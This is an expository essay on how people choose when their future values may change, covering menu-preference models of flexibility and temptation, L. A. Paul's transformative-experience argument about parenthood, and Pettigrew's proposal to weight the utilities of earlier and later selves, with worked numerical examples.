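Strotz wondered why people don't bind themselves more often, and thought the reason was uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. They will also pay to keep their options open. David Kreps gave this a formal treatment in 1979, using preferences over menus. A diner who is sure to order fish gains nothing from a restaurant that also serves meat. If she would rather book a table there than at a place that serves only fish or only meat, she presumably doesn't know which she will want. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, a person who likes flexibility ranks menus as if she were adding up the interests of several possible later selves:

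value of a menu = sum over possible later selves of [weight of that self × utility of its favourite item on the menu]

Aneri might face a choice of this kind if she were unsure whether police work would change her. Suppose one contract ties her to conservation, another ties her to the police, and a third lets her decide in two years. She gives equal weight to two possible later selves. One has her current values and would rate conservation at 8 and police work at 3, while the other has police values and would rate conservation at 4 and police work at 9. Either binding contract is worth 6 to her, and the open one is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. If she pays extra for the open contract, she reveals that she wants her later self to have some say, whichever values it has. Fernando reveals the opposite preference, because he would pay to close an option.

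Her choice of contract does not show why the police self has the weight it does. She may think that she will probably become that self, or she may think it unlikely but care a great deal about that self if it comes about. Halving the self's probability and doubling its utilities leaves its contribution to every menu unchanged. How much consideration Aneri gives to her later values is what Pettigrew wanted to know, and her choices among menus cannot separate it from how likely she thinks those values are. (The utilities do not need a neutral common scale here, because all the products describe her own present ranking of contracts.)

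### The cost of temptation

For Kreps, a longer menu is never worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow it to be worse because it contains something tempting. They give each option two numbers. The number u is how good the option is when nothing else is available, and v is how tempting it is. The value of a menu is

highest u + v on the menu − highest v on the menu

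Suppose that a dieter gives salad a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a burger a u of 2 and a v of 2. In the morning she decides where to have lunch:

| Restaurant serves | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and burgers | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Burgers only | 4 | 2 | 2 |

She would eat the salad at the restaurant that serves both, because the salad's total of 5 beats the burger's 4. But having to resist the burger would make that restaurant worth 2 less to her. She would therefore choose the salad bar, even though she would eat the same meal in both places. If the burger had a v of 4, its total would be 6 and she would give in. The mixed restaurant would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, no better than the one that serves only burgers. Her morning ranking of the restaurants thus shows whether she expects to resist at lunch.

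The formula also appears to solve the problem of comparing utilities across two sets of values. Adding 10 to every v makes no difference, because the formula adds a v and subtracts one, and any change of unit must apply to u and v together. u and v are on a common scale because both come from one person's ranking of menus at one time. For the same reason, v measures how much trouble she now expects the burger to cause her, not how much her lunchtime self would enjoy it.

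### One self or two

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, point out that the same choices allow two interpretations. Take the dieter who would give in. On Strotz's view, her morning self prefers salad and her lunchtime self prefers a burger, so going to the salad bar helps one self at the other's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest instead that she has a single ranking all day:

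1. salad where there are no burgers (worth 5);
2. a burger (worth 2);
3. salad where there are burgers (5 − 4 = 1).

If burgers are available at lunchtime, eating one is her best option, since resisting would be too unpleasant. But even while eating it, she would be better off if the restaurant had never offered it. Commitment is then good for her by every standard she has, and there are no conflicting selves to weigh against each other. Gul and Pesendorfer would judge whether a policy benefits her by asking whether she would vote for it when it is introduced.

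They see this as an advantage, along with the fact that an observer can test a ranking of menus now, without guessing what the person expects of herself. Commitment becomes an ordinary present preference over menus. The approach works well for a dieter avoiding burgers, but it is much less convincing for Fernando. He would sign his agreement for the same reason that the dieter goes to the salad bar, to stop a later self from choosing something else. But in retirement he will think it is right to provide for his children, rather than experience the wish to do so as an unpleasant temptation. An observer would see the same signature whether he was escaping a craving or overruling a person with different values, and only the second possibility raises the question of whose values should count.

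Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, objects that the approach relies on a first period in which the person feels no temptation. A dieter may find the burger restaurant tempting as soon as she thinks about it in the morning, and book a table there. Her choice would then look like that of someone with no self-control problem. Noor's real examples of people who are tempted not to commit include alcoholics who say they want treatment with disulfiram, a drug meant to keep them from drinking, but don't keep taking it.

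Noor proposes looking at delay instead. In typical experiments people take $20 now over $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one. This suggests that distant temptations are easier to resist, so Noor identifies what people think best for themselves with the ranking they approach as both options move further into the future. (Strotz had a similar idea. He would trust Mr Smith to divide his spending between 1960 and 1970, provided that the plan did not start for a couple of years.)

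The test of delay could distinguish Fernando's case from the dieter's. The dieter will probably choose salad again if asked at lunchtime about next month's lunches. If the retired Fernando still prefers his children when the payments are ten years away, immediate temptation can't be the reason. But the test can't help us decide between his two selves, because each ranks distant options by the values he holds at the time.

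The formula may be too simple even as an account of temptation. It implies set betweenness, so combining two menus never produces one worse than both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out plausible cases. Suppose a dieter will crave either crisps or chocolate but doesn't know which. A menu of salad and crisps troubles her only if she craves crisps, and a menu of salad and chocolate only if she craves chocolate. A menu with all three is certain to trouble her, so it is worse than either of the smaller menus. So uncertainty about one's later self, which Kreps used to explain the appeal of longer menus, can also make them less appealing.

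### Judging a choice by what it gave up

Menu choices reveal more about what a person wants her later self to do, or be spared from doing, than about which preferences she wants that self to have. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, approaches the latter through how people judge one another's choices. An investor who wants a business partner keen on money might compare someone who took $10 when the alternative was nothing with someone who took $20 when she could have had $30. The second candidate ended up with more money, but the first showed the preference the investor wants by taking the larger amount available.

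In Ji's model, somebody judges the act of choosing x from a menu A, and values it at

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v represents the ranking that the judge thinks the chooser ought to have, rather than temptation as before. The reference option r(A) is whatever choice from the menu the judge would regard as no better and no worse than having had no choice. Taking the only item on a menu always scores 0, because it reveals no preference.

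Suppose a child can choose between homework and television, which score 10 and 0 in a parent's ideal ranking. A parent who measures the choice against the best option scores homework 0 and television −10. This parent can only be disappointed, and would rather impose homework than risk the wrong choice. A parent who measures it against the worst option scores homework 10 and television 0, and so has a reason to let the child decide. Both parents agree that the child should prefer homework, but they differ in how they value the child's freedom to prefer it. A person can take either attitude towards her own future choices.

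In Ji's most developed version, the reference also depends on what the judge expects. Choosing clean water over dirty water is no reason for pride, because anyone would do it. The value of the reference option has the same form as Gul and Pesendorfer's value of a menu, with the ideal ranking in place of u and the expected ranking in place of v. Ji applies this to a game in which a "dictator" divides money between himself and a passive recipient. Suppose he expects himself to rank divisions by his own share, thinks he should rank them by the recipient's share, and can choose between a fair division (5 each) and a selfish one (6 for himself and 4 for the recipient). The reference is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so choosing the fair division scores 5 − 4 = 1. If he could also choose 7 each, the reference would be worth 14 − 7 = 7, and choosing that division would score 0 because it involves no sacrifice.

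A dictator who cared enough about acting fairly might therefore remove the best division from his own menu. Standard models of temptation rule this out, so observing it would be evidence that people value the act of choosing as well as the outcome. Ji accepts, though, that the dictator might keep the best division because he would feel responsible for throwing it away.

Ji's more direct test avoids this problem by having the recipient choose the dictator. The recipient cares only about his own money and knows that his dictator will have to choose between the fair and the selfish division. He sees what five candidates did in earlier games, where somebody else set the menus and the candidates did not know that anyone would use their choices in this way. Ji's prediction is as follows:

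| Candidate chose | From a menu of | Recipient's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fair division | fair, selfish | 1st |
| 7 each | fair, selfish, 7 each | joint 2nd |
| Fair division | fair only | joint 2nd |
| Selfish division | selfish only | joint 2nd |
| Selfish division | fair, selfish | last |

The earlier games have no effect on the recipient's income, so he has no reason to care who produced the best outcome. He chooses among the candidates' preferences, and an observer can learn his ranking from his choices without asking him. People do something similar when they recruit staff or vote.

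The test can show that someone ranks preferences consistently, but his reason for ranking them is purely instrumental. Anyone who likes money and can interpret evidence should produce this table, including a person who has never had a wish about his own preferences. He wants a fair-minded dictator the way Sen's selfish prisoner wants a less selfish partner. He could give the same ranking whether or not he would like to be fair-minded himself.

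### What a change of mind proves

Many experiments test for conflicts between earlier and later selves by asking people to choose in advance and then letting them reconsider. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about 49% chose a healthy one. When they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again a week later, only 17% did. The later selves may have had different priorities, but the switch alone doesn't establish that.

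Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that this does not follow. Suppose someone knows that there is an 80% chance that she will slightly prefer the unhealthy snack next week, by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that she will feel overfull and prefer the healthy one by 5. Choosing the healthy snack in advance gives her an expected advantage of

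0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

so she chooses it, and four times out of five she then changes her mind. Her earlier and later selves agree completely about what she should eat in each situation. The later self simply knows which situation she is in. If 35% of people are like her and the other 65% differ only in knowing a week ahead how they will feel, 48% will choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day, which is close to what the experiment found.

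With two options, choices rule out a consistent chooser of this kind only if she ranks one snack higher in advance and the other higher on every possible occasion later. Strack and Taubinsky prove similar results for richer sets of options and note that such complete reversals are rare in data. The same caution applies to Aneri. If most recruits planned to leave the police after two years and then stayed, their values might have changed, or they might have discovered that the work suited the values they always had.

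Paying for commitment is better evidence. A consistent chooser would never pay to remove an option, since at worst she could ignore it. Strack and Taubinsky therefore accept that taking up a commitment contract rules out consistent choice in their sense. But it reveals little about the size of the inconsistency, and counting the people who sign such contracts can overstate or understate how common it is. It also doesn't show whether they are restraining a self with other priorities or sparing themselves the effort of resisting temptation. Experimenters can measure inconsistency better in some settings, for example if they can express the value of each snack in money and the value of money stays the same from one occasion to the next.

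### Choosing a self and being given one

A further problem would remain even if an observer could watch someone choose from every possible menu. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, illustrate it with Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally. But she is selfish at heart, and fervently wishes that someone would take the decision out of her hands and give her everything. With invented utilities, her situation might be:

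| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6 | 5 |
| Everything to Norma | 4 | 10 |

Her choices reveal only that 6 is more than 4. An observer who wanted to give her what she prefers would mistakenly give her the equal split. Letting her choose whether to delegate the decision to someone who will give her all the money doesn't help, because she would feel responsible for delegating it.

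Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from choosing x out of the menu X. Another utility function fits her behaviour equally well:

U(X, x) + W(X)

W can be any function of the menu. It adds the same amount to every option on a menu, so it never affects what she picks, but it can make any menu rank above or below any other. Broome's two functions for comfort and excitement had the same flaw when used to compare ages. Bernheim and colleagues prove that even choices among menus, and among menus of menus, do not reveal how a person would rank outcomes that somebody else imposed on her. Researchers can rule out the problem by assuming that people have feelings only about the final choice, but they cannot test that assumption with the same choices.

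Such feelings could matter when someone chooses a future self. Aneri might refuse to join the police because she would feel she was betraying her values, yet be happy to have grown up as the kind of person who joins. Her refusal would show that she does not want to make herself into a police officer, but not that she would rather not be one.

As a remedy, Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner, or a computer did it for them, and they rated their guilt, pride, happiness and four other reactions to each division. The researchers used the participants' own choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to them, and then compared situations that nobody could choose between. People were better off with a given division if the computer picked it than if they picked it themselves, especially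 when it was unequal. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much they liked equality, in some cases enough to reverse the true ranking.

This method assumes that how much guilt, pride and the rest matter to a person stays the same from one situation to another. Bernheim and colleagues tested this across the decisions in their experiment and found that it held. The assumption is much riskier for Aneri, because police training might change both how much guilt she would feel about obeying an order and how much that guilt would matter to her.

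## Whether a future self can be judged before one becomes it

An observer can't work out from Aneri's choices how she would feel about being a police officer, and Aneri may not know either. The invented tables gave the officer's utility for police work as 9, but at 25 Aneri would have to guess that number. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using the choice to become a parent, a common choice that few people can undo.

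### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) uses grocery shopping to illustrate medium and small decisions. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, because the shopper has fairly stable preferences and knows roughly what things cost. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision, because the shopper has nothing to weigh up and just picks one. A big decision threatens to change the person's "rationality base", Ullmann-Margalit's term for the beliefs and desires they would use to make it.

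*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) examines two of Edna Ullmann-Margalit's arguments that reasons cannot justify what she calls "opting." People opt when they make a big decision in full awareness, cannot reverse it, and remain haunted by the option they rejected.

One argument for Aneri's difficulty is that neither the earlier nor the later rationality base is clearly the right one to use. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Beforehand he preferred not to have the preferences of a boring parent, and afterwards he seems to have approved of having them, so whether he chose well depends on which preferences we use to judge the choice.

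The other argument is that reasons always come from within some framework of values, so they cannot justify choosing the framework itself, just as nobody can prove the axioms of a deductive system within that system. Ben-Menahem replies that people's values are not organised like a deductive system, and that people revise them much as scientists revise theories, by seeing where they lead. Disillusioned communists, for example, usually questioned the foundations of their ideology only after they had seen its results. This explains well how people can reason their way out of values they have lived with, but it is less helpful to someone about to take on new values who has not yet seen any results.

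### Paul's argument about parenthood

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguished two problems that big decisions can involve. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, usually what the experience is like. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Trying Vegemite for the first time is normally only epistemically transformative. The man who feared becoming boring faced the problem of personal transformation, because he correctly predicted his new character but still did not know whose opinion of it should count.

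Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that both give a person new knowledge and change them as a person. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, writes that the new knowledge is what changes the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also allows the two changes to happen side by side.

Paul set out her argument in a 2014 book, also called *Transformative Experience*, and in a paper about parenthood, *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015). It has four main premises:

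1. To choose rationally, a person must estimate, at least roughly, the value of each option's possible outcomes, and take the option with the highest expected value.
2. When people decide whether to have a child in the usual way, much of the value they consider lies in what being a parent would be like for them.
3. They cannot estimate that value without knowing what it would be like.
4. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one.

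It follows that people who have a child because of how they imagine parenthood do not choose rationally. Neither do people who stay childless because of how they imagine it, since they would have to make the same comparison.

Paul accepts that other things matter too, such as wanting to pass on one's genes. But the experience of having a child might be so good or so bad that it outweighs them, so a person can't leave it out. To support the fourth premise, she compares a prospective parent with the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like until she leaves, so she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening. According to Paul, carrying, meeting and caring for one's first child is also unlike any earlier experience.

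The argument has a fairly narrow target. *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?* (Paul 2012) describes it as a problem for our ordinary idea of how to make such choices, and says that decision theory can handle them if we choose in another way. Pettigrew adds that the argument assumes that rationality governs how people deliberate as well as what they choose. Suppose someone takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would, and this happens to maximise his expected utility. If rationality governs only the choice, he is rational, and a prospective parent could likewise choose rationally without knowing her utilities. The argument also has little force for people who think that preferences are basic and utilities only summarise them.

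### What a prospective parent can know

Many critics reject the fourth premise. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) points out that many people have helped raise younger siblings, nieces or nephews, and that anyone deciding whether to have a second child already has direct experience of parenthood. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (Sharadin 2015) argues that people can build a picture of parenthood from its more ordinary parts, such as being short of money and sleep. Others think imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening's babysitting, which most people can do.

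Paul replies that anyone who has learned enough from bringing up a sibling has already had the relevant transformative experience. Whether parenthood is transformative then depends on the person. This reply saves the definition, but the argument now applies to fewer people. It remains strongest for changes such as gaining or losing a sense, where nothing in a person's past is a good guide. (One meta-analysis even found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.)

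The third premise is weaker, because people can know something about how good an outcome is without being able to imagine it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It would be rational to look, even with no idea of what looking will be like. Rachel McKinnon makes a similar point about gender transition. A person may not know what life after transition would be like, but if she is severely depressed and at risk of suicide, she may know enough about the alternative to choose.

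### Probabilities for one's own reactions

Pettigrew and several other philosophers answer Paul by arguing that decision theory can handle uncertainty about one's own utilities in the same way it handles uncertainty about the weather. On this "fine-graining" reply, a person considering parenthood divides it into several outcomes, according to how much she would value being a parent, instead of treating it as one outcome with an unknown utility. Each outcome's description fixes its utility, so she only needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, which she can do from what parents report.

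Pettigrew's simplified example has three possible reactions. The percentages are invented, and we can add that remaining childless has a utility of 0 and that she is sure to become a parent if she tries:

| Reaction to being a parent | Utility | Share of parents | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would rather not have had the experience | −12 | 30% | −3.6 |
| It is good, but no better than love, close friendship or a successful career | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
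| It is better than anything else in her life | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |

The expected utility of becoming a parent is −3.6 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8, so she should stay childless, even though 70% of parents are glad they had children. She can conclude this without knowing which reaction she would have or what it would feel like.

The reply deals with the epistemic problem if a parent's 10 is on the same scale as her own 0 for childlessness, but such comparisons between people are disputed. The personal problem remains, because parenthood may already have changed the values of the parents who give the reports. A father who thinks the broken nights were worth it is judging them by the values he has now. If parenthood would change her in the same way, the 10 reflects her later self's values, and by her current values the same life might be worth only 2. She could accept every percentage in the table and still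 not know which self's utilities to put in it. Pettigrew answers that question separately, with his weighted average of different selves' utilities.

### Authenticity and revelation

Paul accepts that people can form probabilities in this way, but objects to basing a choice on them. Someone who has tasted chocolate and strawberry ice cream can imagine eating each before choosing, but a prospective parent who relies on statistics has to set aside her own point of view. Paul thinks this would alienate her from the decision, and that her future would be "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". According to Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024), Paul's standard is so strict that even someone who miraculously knew how good parenthood would be for her would choose inauthentically, unless she had learned it by imagining the experience.

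Pettigrew replies that the statistics are evidence about the person's own utilities. The prospective parent uses other parents' reactions to predict how much she would value being a parent, whereas someone who settles a moral question by following the majority has stopped asking what she herself thinks is right. This reply seems right, since a patient who reads about a drug's side effects before agreeing to take it is still making her own decision.

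People do seem to care about authenticity in such choices. Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo asked people to imagine choosing between two romantic partners, one who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. Most favoured the one who felt right, even though they were told that the method used to assess the match was accurate. They also leaned more towards intuition when they thought a choice involved authenticity. But this only shows that people like to make some decisions by feeling, not that a decision informed by statistics is any less their own.

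Paul proposes choosing for the sake of revelation. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, can ask whether she wants to discover what it tastes like, whether or not she ends up liking it. Similarly, a prospective parent can ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become.

Few philosophers have accepted Paul's proposal. Pettigrew objects that discovering what parenthood is like and becoming a parent are the same outcome, so describing it differently changes nothing. Paul is only asking people to ignore everything about the outcome except its novelty. They could just as well ignore everything except its moral value, or ignore only the one thing they can't know. Villiger reports a related dilemma. If the value of discovery lies in how discovering feels, it is as hard to know in advance as the rest of the experience.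 If it lies elsewhere, the unknown value of the experience might outweigh it, and Paul rejected relying on other known values for that same reason.

Curiosity also seems a poor reason to have a child, who will have to live with the result. Paul could answer that choosing out of self-interest is open to the same moral complaint. But the proposal doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a family and entering a monastery, because both would reveal a great deal.

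### Whether the probabilities amount to knowledge

Sarah Moss objects to the probabilities themselves. She thinks beliefs about probabilities can be knowledge, just as other beliefs can. Suppose two people are each 60% confident that a coin will land heads. One knows how the coin is weighted, while the other trusts an expert who, this time, made the number up. Both have good reason for their confidence, and the number happens to be right, but only the first person knows that heads is 60% likely.

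Statistics often fall short of knowledge in a different way. About 0.7% of people will die in the next year, but that doesn't tell us the chance that a particular man of 35 will, because the rate among men of his age may be quite different. A prospective parent also belongs to many groups, such as anxious people, adoptive parents or people with relatives nearby. Suppose that in one of her groups the worst reaction is ten percentage points less common than in the table and the best is ten points more common. The expected utility of parenthood is then

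0.2 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 1.4

and she should have the child. Moss holds that a probability can give someone a reason to act only if she knows it. She also thinks that high stakes make more of these alternatives relevant. Statistics may therefore be good enough for choosing between Marmite and Vegemite but not for choosing to have a child.

Pettigrew points out that this objection is not specific to transformative experiences. It would apply equally to a doctor whose evidence is that a treatment cures 98% of patients and seriously harms the rest. He agrees that a prospective parent should not simply adopt the overall percentages. But he thinks the reason is that doing so would be unjustified, since she is aware of relevant groups in which the figures may differ. She can fix this by including that uncertainty in her estimate. For example, she might be moderately anxious and think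 it equally likely that anxious parents react like everyone else, or that 50% of them have the worst reaction, 40% the middle one and 10% the best. The second possibility has an expected utility of −3.8, so her overall estimate is

0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × (−3.8) = −2.3

Moss could reply that this still isn't knowledge, because the chooser's reaction may depend on things she has never thought of. Pettigrew answers that by this standard hardly anyone would know the chance of rain in the next ten minutes. He also denies that knowing a probability is always a better goal than having good evidence for one. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may do at least as well with good evidence that rain is at least 90% likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50% likely.

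Pettigrew's reply shows that a person can choose rationally on imperfect evidence, but the evidence may not favour either option. If it equally justifies the percentages that give −0.8 and those that give 1.4, she may adopt either set, so she may rationally have a child or not. Pettigrew notes that Moss's principle permits the same choices if combined with a rule that allows any option favoured by at least one of the probabilities left open. Neither view then gives the prospective parent much guidance. Ruth Chang suggests that when other reasons don't settle the choice, a person can create or strengthen a reason by committing herself to one option, and so make herself someone for whom that choice is rational. Whether people can create reasons by an act of will is controversial.

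### When risk is part of the value

*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023, Cambridge University Press) raises a problem for how Pettigrew measures utilities. Pettigrew uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which assigned a utility to Aneri's library job by comparing the certainty of having it with a gamble. Randell argues that this method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Many mountaineers value reaching the summit of Everest partly because they might not have made it. If we ask how much they would value being certain to reach it, we are asking about a different and less valuable experience.

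Randell thinks the same is true of many transformative choices. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and may later be proud of having helped her students in spite of that risk. Randell rejects the obvious solution of including the risk in the outcome, as in "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb", because a danger the climber is guaranteed to overcome is not a real danger. Randell also rejects the suggestion that parents' or teachers' reports already take the risk into account, because if they did, those people couldn't have arrived at their utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

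The first of these replies is not entirely convincing. A climber at the summit knows that she succeeded and can still value the fact that she might have failed, so that fact can be part of the outcome. But the method requires offering her that outcome for certain in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. The criticism therefore counts more against one way of measuring utilities than against assigning probabilities to one's own reactions. It also matters less for parenthood than for mountaineering since, as Randell accepts, dangers to a child only make being a parent worse.

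### Aspiration and small steps

The prospective parent discussed so far has to judge her future self all at once. But the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose, a process she calls aspiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. At first she can't taste what connoisseurs taste, so she can't fully appreciate the value she is trying to acquire. But she has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason based on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of something good. As she learns, she better understands why the effort was worthwhile.

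On this view, it can be rational to work towards a self that one can't yet assess properly. The choice can also be authentic, because it comes from the person's own efforts to become that self. Callard thinks even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul suggests, since many people spend years thinking about it and learning what it involves before they decide. Giang, who would like to value frivolity a little more, is a good example of an aspirant. He can spend some evenings with Gail, notice whether the jokes begin to seem worthwhile, and stop if they don't.

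Ullmann-Margalit gave similar practical advice. She thought people who can't opt rationally may still be able to opt reasonably, for instance by living together before they marry. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes a framework that includes taking small, reversible steps, learning from people who have faced the same choice, and limiting possible harm, for example by finding somewhere to live before emigrating.

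Small steps can still end badly, as they could for Scott Alexander's Gandhi, and being able to reverse a step protects someone only while she would still want to reverse it. Aspirants can also be wrong about what they are working towards. A cult recruit may sense just as strongly that the group offers something good he doesn't yet understand. Callard's account explains how he can rationally try to find out, but he still needs a way to tell whether he is learning to see a real value or only getting used to the group.

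Sudden and unwanted changes are harder to fit into the account. Saul did not aspire to become a Christian before his conversion on the road to Damascus. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, stress that people are open to transformation because they are vulnerable and dependent on others, and that many of the resulting changes are bad or mixed. Someone who learns that she has a terminal illness may come to value different things without having worked towards them. Slow changes can be unwanted too. Fernando expects to drift away from caring about charities, and Aneri would come to value conformity as a side effect of her job.

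This does not refute Callard, who explains how people can rationally pursue new values and need not claim that they acquire all their values that way. But a single choice can involve both kinds of change. The man who feared becoming boring could have aspired to be a father and prepared by spending time with his friends' children. He would still have expected to put up with the dull conversation. His aspiration would have given him a reason to have the child, but he would have had to weigh that reason against a loss he minded at the time and knew he would probably stop minding.

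## Comparing and combining the values of different selves

The man who feared becoming boring had to weigh a loss he minded before the change against a satisfaction he would feel only after it. Weighing them gives some importance to both his earlier and his later values. Several philosophers have tried to avoid this weighing by arguing that only one set of values should count.

### Answers that use one set of values

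One policy is to decide by current values alone. In a post on OUPblog, Pettigrew imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when he turns 80. He loves Disney World now, so on this policy he should pay a lot for the pass, even though he expects it to bore him at 80. A defender can reply that Pettigrew now wants to enjoy himself, and that a pass he won't enjoy doesn't help with that. The example is therefore a weaker objection than the complaint that someone who followed this policy could never willingly outgrow her values.

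The opposite policy is to decide by the values one will hold later. Suppose Pettigrew has to make a will he can never change, and wants to leave everything to a health charity that works in very poor areas. He has watched many people drift to the political right as they age, and he might do the same. But he abhors the views he would then hold, and sees no reason to let them determine where his money goes.

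Some theorists deny any conflict, because they think a person's basic values never change. They would treat every case like the ice cream case, where only the flavour that gives pleasure changes. On this view, we should score each moment of a life by how fully the person gets what they want at that moment, and add up the scores.

Pettigrew objects with the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she will badly want to have written one, but she won't value a half-finished one. Once she finishes, she will stop caring about having written it, as she has heard novelists do. She therefore never has the finished novel at a time when she values it, so the project scores nothing. Yet it seems rational for her to work towards something she wants. A defender could instead score each moment by how much Chinara then values her whole life, which would give the writing years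 a high score. But that amounts to averaging the values of her different selves, as Pettigrew himself recommends.

A further possibility is that there is one correct utility function, and people's changing values are changing opinions about it. Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and may join the army. She thinks that a soldier's life is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and that a civilian's is worth 5. By 30 she will be 90% confident of one of the two figures for soldiering, so she will rate it at

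0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

She can't tell whether she will later value soldiering at 8.2 or 1.8, and the average of the two is 5, which is what she thinks it is worth now. Her present estimate already takes her later opinions into account, so she doesn't have to choose between her selves.

Unlike Effie, Fernando knows which way his opinions will move. If he expects to learn something about what parents owe their children, he should start changing his mind now. If he expects only to become more selfish, he can ignore his later opinion, just as someone who has taken magic mushrooms can ignore his coming belief that he is floating in outer space. So disagreements between selves are ordinary questions about whose judgement to trust.

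Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others. For example, the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the proposal requires an objective fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much, and he does not find it credible that there is such a fact. This seems right, but part of the proposal still holds. If Aneri thinks police work would teach her something about the worth of conformity, she has a reason to take the officer's opinion seriously, whatever she thinks about combining values.

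The remaining option is to let second-order preferences decide. David Strohmaier, reviewing Pettigrew's book, suggests that they deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially since they come up again later. But a person's second-order preferences can change along with her other values, so they often leave her with the same problem.

### Judging a life by the person who leads it

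Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. These invented numbers describe her attitudes, with a plus sign for a life she would be glad to have and a minus sign for one she would be unhappy with:

| | Being married | Being single |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she marries | +2 | +4 |
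| Her attitudes if she stays single | −1 | −3 |

Bykvist argues that what is prudent depends on how she feels about a life while leading it, not on how she would have felt about a life she never led. She should therefore compare the +2 with the −3, and marry. She would sometimes envy single people, but that is better than being single and miserable.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist adds that we risk incoherence if we think both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for her. In this example, she would be glad to be married and unhappy to be single, so marriage seems good for her and single life bad. But once married, she would prefer to be single, which suggests that the bad life is better for her than the good one. The contradiction disappears if we ignore her attitudes to the life she doesn't lead.

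McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts the solution in its broadest form. The solution also works here without a precise common scale, because one number is positive and the other negative. But this requires a real dividing line between being glad of a life and being unhappy with it, and preferences between gambles do not establish one. If she would be glad of either life, she would still have to work out which self would be gladder.

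The same reasoning favours police work for Aneri, by 9 to 8. Pettigrew would object that this ignores how little she thinks of police work now. But Bykvist is asking only what is prudent, meaning what is good for the person herself. Aneri might agree that police work would be better for her and still turn it down, because she cares about things besides her own good.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

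Pettigrew describes *Prudence for Changing Selves* as the work closest to his own. He wants a rule that covers everything a person cares about. He compares a person to a university and the current self to its chief executive, who makes decisions for all the selves until the next self takes over.

To apply the rule, Aneri lists what might happen if she takes each job, including how her values would develop. For each possibility, she considers how highly each self that would exist rates it, and takes a weighted average of the ratings, with weights that add up to 1. If she isn't sure what will happen, she uses these averages as the utilities to calculate each job's expected utility.

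The probabilities are the ones she assigns now. Pettigrew sees no need to average her selves' beliefs, since all her selves are trying to believe what is true, and her current beliefs should already reflect whatever she knows about the others'. Her selves have no such common aim in what they value. If a group's leader made decisions using her own best estimate of the facts, the other members could hardly call it unfair, but they could if she used only her own values.

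In Aneri's case, let w be the weight on her current values, and give the rest to the self that each job would produce. The conservation job leaves her values alone, so both selves rate it at 8, and it scores 8 whatever w is. Her current self rates police work at 3 and the officer rates it at 9, so it scores

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

This is more than 8 only if w is below 1/6, so Aneri should join the police only if she gives the officer more than five times the weight she gives her current self. The officer's rating of 4 for conservation work doesn't count, because Aneri won't become an officer if she takes the conservation job.

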